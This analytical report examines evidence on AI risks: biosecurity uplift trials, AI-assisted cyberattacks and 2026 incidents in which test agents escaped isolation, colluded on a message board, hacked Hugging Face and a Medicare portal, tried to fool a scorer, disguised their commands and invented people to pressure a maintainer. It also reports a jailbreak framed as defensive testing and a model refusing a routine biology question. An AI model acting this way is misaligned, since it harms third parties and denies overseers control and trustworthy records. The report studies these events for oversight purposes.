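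### The burden of proof

A company that must add safeguards unless it can rule out a danger bears the burden of proof. It can meet that burden only if it says how much help it wants to rule out, because no experiment can prove that a model will never help anyone. If a company had promised safeguards unless it could rule out a fivefold increase in novices' success, the Active Site trial would have come close to settling whether mid-2025 models needed them. Ruling out a 40% increase would take a trial with thousands of participants. A company that gives no figure can keep its safeguards forever, or drop them whenever it likes, without contradicting itself.

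Refusing biology questions on biosecurity grounds can also hinder legitimate research. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test from September 2026 in which a researcher and a molecular biologist asked several models a routine question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. The biologist rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's. The test used one question and one judge, and it does not show whether the open-weight models would have answered a dangerous question. If they would, Anthropic's refusals inconvenience researchers without stopping an attacker who is willing to switch models.

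METR still advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Good filters take months to develop, and using them early gives companies time to reduce mistaken refusals.

People who are more worried about AI object that when experts say an attack would still take skill and materials that a chatbot cannot supply, the experts are often assuming how strong those barriers are. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

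The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. Novices did face a real skill barrier, but specialists misjudged which tasks would be hard and how hard they would be. Hong and colleagues had thought growing cells would be difficult for novices because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 17 virology experts to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 30% of participants would complete all the core tasks without AI, but under 7% did.

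The effect of the materials barrier is even less certain because the trial removed it. Governments could measure part of that effect by placing harmless test orders with companies that sell synthetic DNA and counting how many the companies catch. Without such figures, nobody can say how much protection order screening adds when a model gives better advice.

### Known attempts

There is little public evidence of people trying to use AI for biological weapons, and most of it comes from the AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. A report by the Greek site enikos.gr on a *New York Times* analysis adds that some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories. Those requests do not prove hostile intent, because a state laboratory might have been working on a vaccine, which can require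 much of the same knowledge. The people making them also probably had training and equipment, so the novice trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps them.

In the same analysis, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy says chatbots have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk. He thinks this may change as specialised biology models improve. Scientists have already used such models, which learn directly from genetic data, to design viruses that infect bacteria. Neither the virology test nor the Active Site trial covers these specialised models.

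Terrorists have used chatbots for other kinds of weapon. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including for designing explosive devices. This suggests that at least some people who want to kill will ask AI for whatever help it can give. But explosives are much easier to make than biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts at biological attacks had failed.

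There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledged in October 2026. In the Irish Times, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, predicts a "Mythos moment" for biology and potentially a serious incident by about September 2027. If nothing happens by then, his timing will have been wrong, but people who expect such an attack once in several decades will have learned very little.

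### What would change people's minds

A new trial could change more minds on both sides than another year without an attack would. METR gives a 15-percentage-point increase in novices' success as an example of a result that people could now interpret, because the first trial established how well novices do without AI. If 25% of novices finished with current models and 5% without, it would be hard to argue that the need for skill still protects the public as well as it did before AI.

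Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts how such a result would change their estimate of the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% if AI still didn't greatly increase novices' success, and 0.7% if it multiplied their success by five. So even a fivefold increase would leave most of them thinking such an outbreak very unlikely. But for an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points amounts to 400 expected deaths in a single year, which could justify considerable inconvenience to researchers.

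People who favour precautions would be reassured by a large trial in which practised users of current models did hardly better than people with only the internet, along with evidence that suppliers catch most suspicious orders. Those findings would be a reason to relax safeguards against novices using those models, but they would not settle whether AI helps experts.

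## Cyberattacks and AI agents: from test results to real incidents

Researchers can check hacking tests against many real AI-assisted attacks, which they cannot do for biology tests because no such attacks are known. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of Bengio's two later reviews, found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated hacking. It listed AI-enabled hacking as a risk that might emerge as models improved, and noted that researchers disagreed about how likely this was. By the end of July 2026, spies and criminals had used AI to break into real systems, and AI agents had done so without anyone telling them to.

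The table sets these events beside test results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models.

| Date | Tests and expert reviews | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No substantial evidence of automated sophisticated hacking, according to Bengio's interim review | |
| September 2025 | | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state uses Claude against about 30 organisations |
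| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can do doubles every 8 months | Anthropic makes the campaign public |
| February 2026 | AISI shortens its estimate to 4.7 months | Amazon reports a criminal campaign against more than 600 devices |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finishes a 32-step simulated attack | Earliest known case of a Claude model breaking into a real system during a test |
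| July 2026 | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; agents in an AISI test target real people |

### What the tests measured

AISI has tracked AI models' hacking skill since 2023, partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In early 2024 the best models could barely do the beginners' exercises, and no model could do an expert-level one before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level exercises 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

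Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack involves many steps across several computers. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to do this. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

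With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. If it was 30%, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A real company might notice the first failure, though. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

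AISI also measures time horizons, as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. A government that relied on the first estimate would have expected time horizons to nearly triple in a year, rather than grow almost sixfold as the second estimate implies.

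These estimates are least certain for the best models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not show where it would start to fail. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. That improvement could be luck, but the newer version also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before.

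Epoch AI reports that sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a catastrophe within weeks. But AISI's results pointed to attacks on weakly defended systems, and such attacks could increase for some time without looking like a catastrophe.

### People who attack with AI

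In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions, such as which stolen data to keep. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude's work was unreliable, and some of the passwords it reported finding did not work.

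Outsiders could not check much of this, because Anthropic published few of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same group. The company also had mixed incentives, since the report showed that its product had helped spies, but also that the product was powerful and its security team had caught them.

Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, about seven months before any model finished AISI's simulated attack. The spies could supply whatever judgement the model lacked, so they did not need one that could do everything. If a government had waited to act until a model could complete a whole attack alone, it would have been late. A test of what a model can do by itself may therefore understate the danger from a model working with a skilled person.

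Criminals have used AI in similar ways. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon's security staff reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on to easier targets when defences were better. That fits AISI's finding that models are most dangerous to weakly protected systems.

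ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that by spring 2026 a vice-president of the security company Forescout was calling AI tools "a standard part of the attacker toolkit". Forescout sells protection against such attackers, so the remark is weak evidence of how common these tools are. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in their operations, but they too rely largely on AI companies' own security analyses. The evidence shows that AI-assisted attacks happen, but not how many would have failed without AI.

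### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, or tried to, with no human attacker. The attacks happened while researchers were testing how well the agents could hack.

The largest case began with a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In July, OpenAI gave these tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

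OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents got around the isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

By then the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answers legitimately, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that many were preoccupied with the scorer. The version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not make this check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

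Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at activity between 7 and 13 July. They read only part of the record themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their counts are therefore approximate, but much better than outsiders usually get. OpenAI did not pay them, though it gave them free use of its models, and it could remove confidential details before publication.

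Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the attackers had tampered with its public models, but it had to rebuild the affected computers and replace credentials. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

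When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards unexpectedly blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. Its staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. This is a serious concern for proposals to restrict open-weight models, since such restrictions could have slowed Hugging Face's investigation.

### What Anthropic and AISI found

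OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

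The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but carried on. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three breaches.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, it reasoned that the attack would be real if the internet was. It later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, an unreleased research version, broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

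AISI had its own case that month, described in its *Incident Report*. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

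AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so none of them had to escape containment. Nobody had instructed them either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known extent | About 700 agents in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
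| Known damage | Private data and credentials taken | Credentials and several hundred rows of data exposed; malicious package ran on 15 systems | No real-world harm found |

Anthropic found one such run in about 23,500, while AISI found one in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, AISI's rate was nine runs in 43. The gap between Anthropic's and AISI's rates shows how much the results depend on the set-up, and none of these figures measures how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI attributes some of the behavior to a mistake that made the task look impossible to solve within its scope, but agents also did it in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

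The real damage was small in all three cases. AISI warns, however, that the attempts sometimes came close to succeeding and failed because someone was alert, not because of a technical barrier. A busier maintainer might have accepted the code.

### Whether this was loss of control

The July attack does not refute Bengio and colleagues' February judgement that loss of control, which they define strictly, was beyond current systems. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the attack by stopping the runs, and it began to do so on 19 July. Loss of control in the strict sense would require agents to keep running after their developer tried to stop them, for example by copying themselves to computers the developer could not reach.

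The attack makes the February assessment less reassuring. OpenAI did not stop its agents for more than a week because it did not know about the attack. In that time, the agents worked in large groups, found previously unknown security flaws, and tried to falsify the records of their own actions. All these abilities would help an AI system trying to stay out of human control.

Bengio's 2024 and 2026 reviews reached much the same conclusion on loss of control, that current systems lack the necessary abilities, although AI had advanced a great deal between them. This conclusion does not show how close systems are to gaining those abilities. Policymakers would learn more if such reviews listed the abilities a system would need and identified those researchers had already observed.

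### Misaligned agents or ordinary security failures

People who agree on the facts of these incidents disagree about what they mean. Some see badly run tests, while others see early evidence of misalignment, the AI safety field's term for systems that pursue something other than what people intend.

The first group can point to predictions that came true. AI safety researchers have warned for years about reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. They have also argued that gaining access and resources would be useful for systems with very different goals. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help the agents as a group. It also found that probing the test's infrastructure and communicating without permission became more common during a training run that fed into the main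 model. OpenAI lists both misalignment and its own missing safeguards as causes of the attack.

One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal attributes the agents' actions to ordinary security failures. Its two authors have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims about the environment, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the agents learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and a virtually unlimited computing budget in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off.

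They compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out when it will fail. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards, and they think attention to misalignment has taken time from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI.

Some of OpenAI's findings support them. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and supporting software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic describes the breaches by its own models as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had reason to think the targets were part of the exercise.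 A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But the essay's explanation is also a fairly good description of how misalignment arises. The agents learned to cheat because training rewarded it, and then cheated in a new setting in a way nobody wanted. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a name that fits a system that grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted. Researchers can worry about misalignment without believing that the agents were conscious or had desires.

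The comparison with test flights also has a weakness. Engineers expect a prototype to fail, but they test it away from bystanders. OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

The agents were trying to get a high score on a test, but they got in one another's way and gained nothing. Those who see the attack as a preview of something much worse have to explain why it was so pointless. There is no sign of a long-term plan, and Anthropic likewise saw no evidence in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The newsletter Big Technology takes a middle position, calling the attack a glimpse of what many people in Silicon Valley fear but treating their larger fears as speculation for now.

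### What each explanation predicts

If poor security was the main cause, incidents like these should become rare once companies isolate their tests, monitor them as they run and stop setting impossible tasks, even as models improve. An editorial in The Korea Times offers some support, noting that newer models often do better on safety tests than their less capable predecessors. The unreleased Claude model that stopped by itself also fits this explanation, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

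If misalignment was the main cause, agents should keep finding ways around new controls, and similar behavior should eventually turn up in products people use. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent further incidents as agents become more capable.

An incident in the autumn was a small test of these predictions. OpenAI had tightened its controls in August. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around the new internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. That counts somewhat against the view that known security practices are enough. But OpenAI identified the problem and stopped the run, and the agent did far less than the agents in July did.

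The strongest evidence for either side would come from models in ordinary use. A serious unsanctioned attack by a released model with its safeguards on would greatly weaken the argument in Breakthrough Journal. If several years passed without one, while agents became much more capable and companies looked hard for such attacks, that would be evidence against the view that misalignment will get worse.

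Safeguards can also be removed, so their success is only partly reassuring. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-weight ones, will soon be as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who runs such a model can leave out the instructions and monitoring that made OpenAI's models behave better. So even if the set-up was entirely at fault, other people will soon be able to recreate it, by accident or on purpose.

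### Pauses, a shelved model and official inquiries

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in all training and testing where its more capable models use tools. When the system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

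Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a breach. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes at the company. AISI stopped its exercise within about an hour of discovering the problem, and now requires its testers to justify internet access.

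OpenAI went further after the September incident and paused all training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Within days, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

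OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the clearest case so far of a company holding back a finished model because of test evidence rather than damage the model had done. But the July attack had made that evidence much harder to ignore. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved the model if its earlier agents had never attacked anyone.

Governments mostly responded with inquiries. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the Hugging Face breach, and in November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, but Axios reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

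METR wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks the researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Such an investigation could help settle the dispute over misalignment by showing how much of the behavior came from training and how much from the test conditions.

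### Whether the warnings came in time

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July security staff repaired an outage that the agents had caused, incidentally wiping the board the agents used for messages. Those in charge of the response did not understand what the board was, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

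OpenAI thus had about six weeks between its staff's first observation and the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed the warning signs or failed to act on them. The warnings were of little use because the people who saw them either did not realize they were important or did not tell someone who would stop the tests.

After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that such a delay could have had far worse consequences if the target had been a bank or a hospital.

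The public warning worked better for Anthropic, which started its review within two days of OpenAI's announcement and found breaches going back to April. It did not work for AISI, whose agents still had open internet access when they took unsanctioned actions in its exercise between 25 and 28 July, after the whole field had heard about Hugging Face. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI is a government institute that specialises in these dangers, and if it needed more than four days to act on such a warning, a legislature will need much longer.

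Overall, though, the record on hacking supports those who expect warning signs as danger builds. Experts identified the risk in 2024, test scores rose for two years, and the first attacks by agents did little damage. Companies then changed their practices within weeks. A government could reasonably expect further warnings before a catastrophic cyberattack.

Hacking incidents range from a stolen password to a failed power grid, so small ones are likely to come first and serve as warnings. Hacking also leaves records. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because they had the agents' messages and reasoning. There is less reason to expect such warnings for other risks. A biological attack, for example, might have no minor version that reveals the danger.

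Those records are already becoming less dependable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised which commands they were running, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but investigators have to rely on the same transcripts.

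## Whether harm would be noticed if it were happening

Many harms have no victim who notices them and leave no detailed record, unlike the attack on Hugging Face. People who think AI is fairly safe point to how little serious harm anyone has documented, while people who fear it reply that nobody is looking properly. To judge between them, we need to know how likely a harm is to be noticed if it occurs.

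### How much an empty record shows

A lack of reports is evidence of a lack of harm only to the extent that someone would have reported the harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a harm is occurring, as judged before looking at the record, and r the chance that at least one case would have become public by now if it is. If there are no false reports, the probability of harm after finding an empty record is

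p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals have begun using AI for a new kind of fraud, and a year passes without any reports of it.

| Chance that a case would have become public | Probability of harm after a silent year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A year without reports should nearly convince the official that the fraud isn't happening if reporting is good, but it should barely change the official's mind if reporting is poor.

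Additional years without a report are weaker evidence against harm than they seem. If harm is occurring and has a 10% chance of being reported each year, five years without a report would lower the probability of harm from 30% to about 20%, but only if each year brings a new chance of discovery. If there are no reports because nobody collects the relevant data, the fifth year adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

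The formula also shows that worried people can't count a lack of reports as evidence of harm, however bad the reporting is.

### What the incident databases count

Several projects collect cases of AI harm. The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by deployed AI systems. Anyone can submit a case, and most of the evidence comes from news stories. The database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 incidents added between May and July. An earlier roundup by Atherton counted 108 between November and January.

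That is a rise of 37%, but it doesn't show that harm rose by the same amount. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo. Others were old cases newly added to the database, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

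Even the yearly totals are uncertain. RockCyber, a security firm's blog, cites 362 incidents for 2025 from Stanford's AI Index, up from 233 in 2024, while TechRound (2026) reports 346 from the database behind the Index. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database keeps adding cases to past years, which is one reason such counts differ.

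The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find and classify news stories about AI. It listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, and the total had grown by more than 500 by early December. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies this definition broadly. The hazards listed for one day in November include a new Israeli cruise missile, funding for Indian intelligence satellites and a speech about jobs by a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The total is therefore a poor count of harm. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention.

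The Loss of Control Observatory, backed by the British government, searches X for posts in which people describe AI systems deceiving them or evading their control. In one case, an Australian's AI agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026. Over 300 were from July, nearly twice as many as in June. The news about Hugging Face also broke in July, so people may have become more likely to recognise such behaviour and post about it.

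The number of reports of harm from AI depends on how much people use it, how often it does harm and what share of that harm is reported. If use grows by half and the share reported grows by a third, reports will double even if AI is no more dangerous per use. Airlines can divide accidents by flights to get an accident rate, but the public has no comparable figure for how many tasks AI agents carry out.

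Companies see far more incidents than the databases record. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. Atherton's roundup, which covers three months, lists 11 incidents under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Most of the companies' cases may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check that from a database of news stories.

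### What aviation and medicine do differently

In aviation and medicine, governments collect reports of problems instead of relying on journalists to find them. Bommasani and colleagues describe how NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Some reporting systems also offer people limited protection from punishment, because a pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake may not report it. Regulators can use such systems to learn from near misses as well as crashes.

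The United States collects reports of illness after vaccination in a similar way. In 1999 the system received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. Some babies develop it without the vaccine, so the reports could not prove the vaccine was responsible. But they were enough for officials to suspend its use while researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated babies. The comparison confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

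Officials could act on so few reports because doctors recognised an unusual condition and knew which babies had received the vaccine. A doctor treating a suicidal teenager may not know whether the patient uses a chatbot, and no official register records chatbot use.

A legal duty to report harm doesn't guarantee that people will report it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They expect reporting to work best when the people who have to report also benefit from solving the problem. They also cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably much larger.

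For AI, they recommend requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily. They would start with a short, precise list of harms, because broad criteria have sometimes brought other agencies too many useless reports, and expand it as officials learn. But a short list may exclude near misses, from which aviation learns so much. For example, an AI agent's break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 did little damage but showed how long such an event can go unnoticed.

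### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run its commands. It opened non-public files but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records.

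Australian officials did not notice the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted the company to review its earlier training and testing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security staff had recorded the case by 12 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

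Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a minister's representative asked whether anyone had told it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

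OpenAI took about 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A 15-day deadline like California's, running from discovery, would have brought the email forward by only two weeks. Saving more time would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents as they worked, or the agency to detect the intrusion. Albanese told reporters that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

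The first notification was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that by the end of September, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early reports are still worth having. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

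Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the hack's impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seems right, but officials were lucky that the agent sought only statistics. If it had altered figures, researchers might have used the false numbers all summer.

The table compares the time from the event to public disclosure in five cases from 2026. The dates for Canada and Philadelphia come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

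| Case | Date | Made public | Delay | Brought to light by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face |
| Claude model's false tip to Philadelphia police about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic |
| Claude models' breaches of three organisations | From April | 30 July | At least 91 days | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | 97 days | OpenAI |
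| Failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives | From 28 May | 28 September | 123 days | Transluce, a research group |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems within days, while the other cases took nearly 12 weeks or more. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents had targeted the Canadian archives. The Philadelphia police system had marked the false tip as spam, so nobody there had reason to investigate. The table can include only cases that someone eventually found, so the typical delay for all such cases is probably longer.

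On 10 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report rogue agents to federal officials immediately, according to the Turkish news report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* from TRT Haber. In the Medicare case, such a rule would have saved about 29 of the 84 days.

Companies are also more likely to find the harms they have decided to track. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as a major risk alongside hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit a framework for preventing severe harms, which the company defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in a document written to meet new legal requirements. Future of Being Human's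 *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly increased in between. OpenAI still investigated misuse during that time, but it had no published threshold that outsiders could use to tell when manipulation had become serious.

### Jobs and the problem of attribution

Some harms never appear as incidents. A graduate who doesn't get a job seldom learns whether the employer used AI instead, or whether there was ever a vacancy. Only five of the 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database concerned economic harms, such as those from layoffs and pricing. This low count is almost no evidence about AI's effect on employment, because researchers have to look for that effect in statistics.

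The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to estimate the 19% employment gap mentioned earlier for workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. They published that estimate in August 2026. Their first version, a year earlier, estimated a 13% gap. The method compares jobs within the same firm over time, so a bank cutting all its hiring because interest rates have risen would not by itself create a gap.

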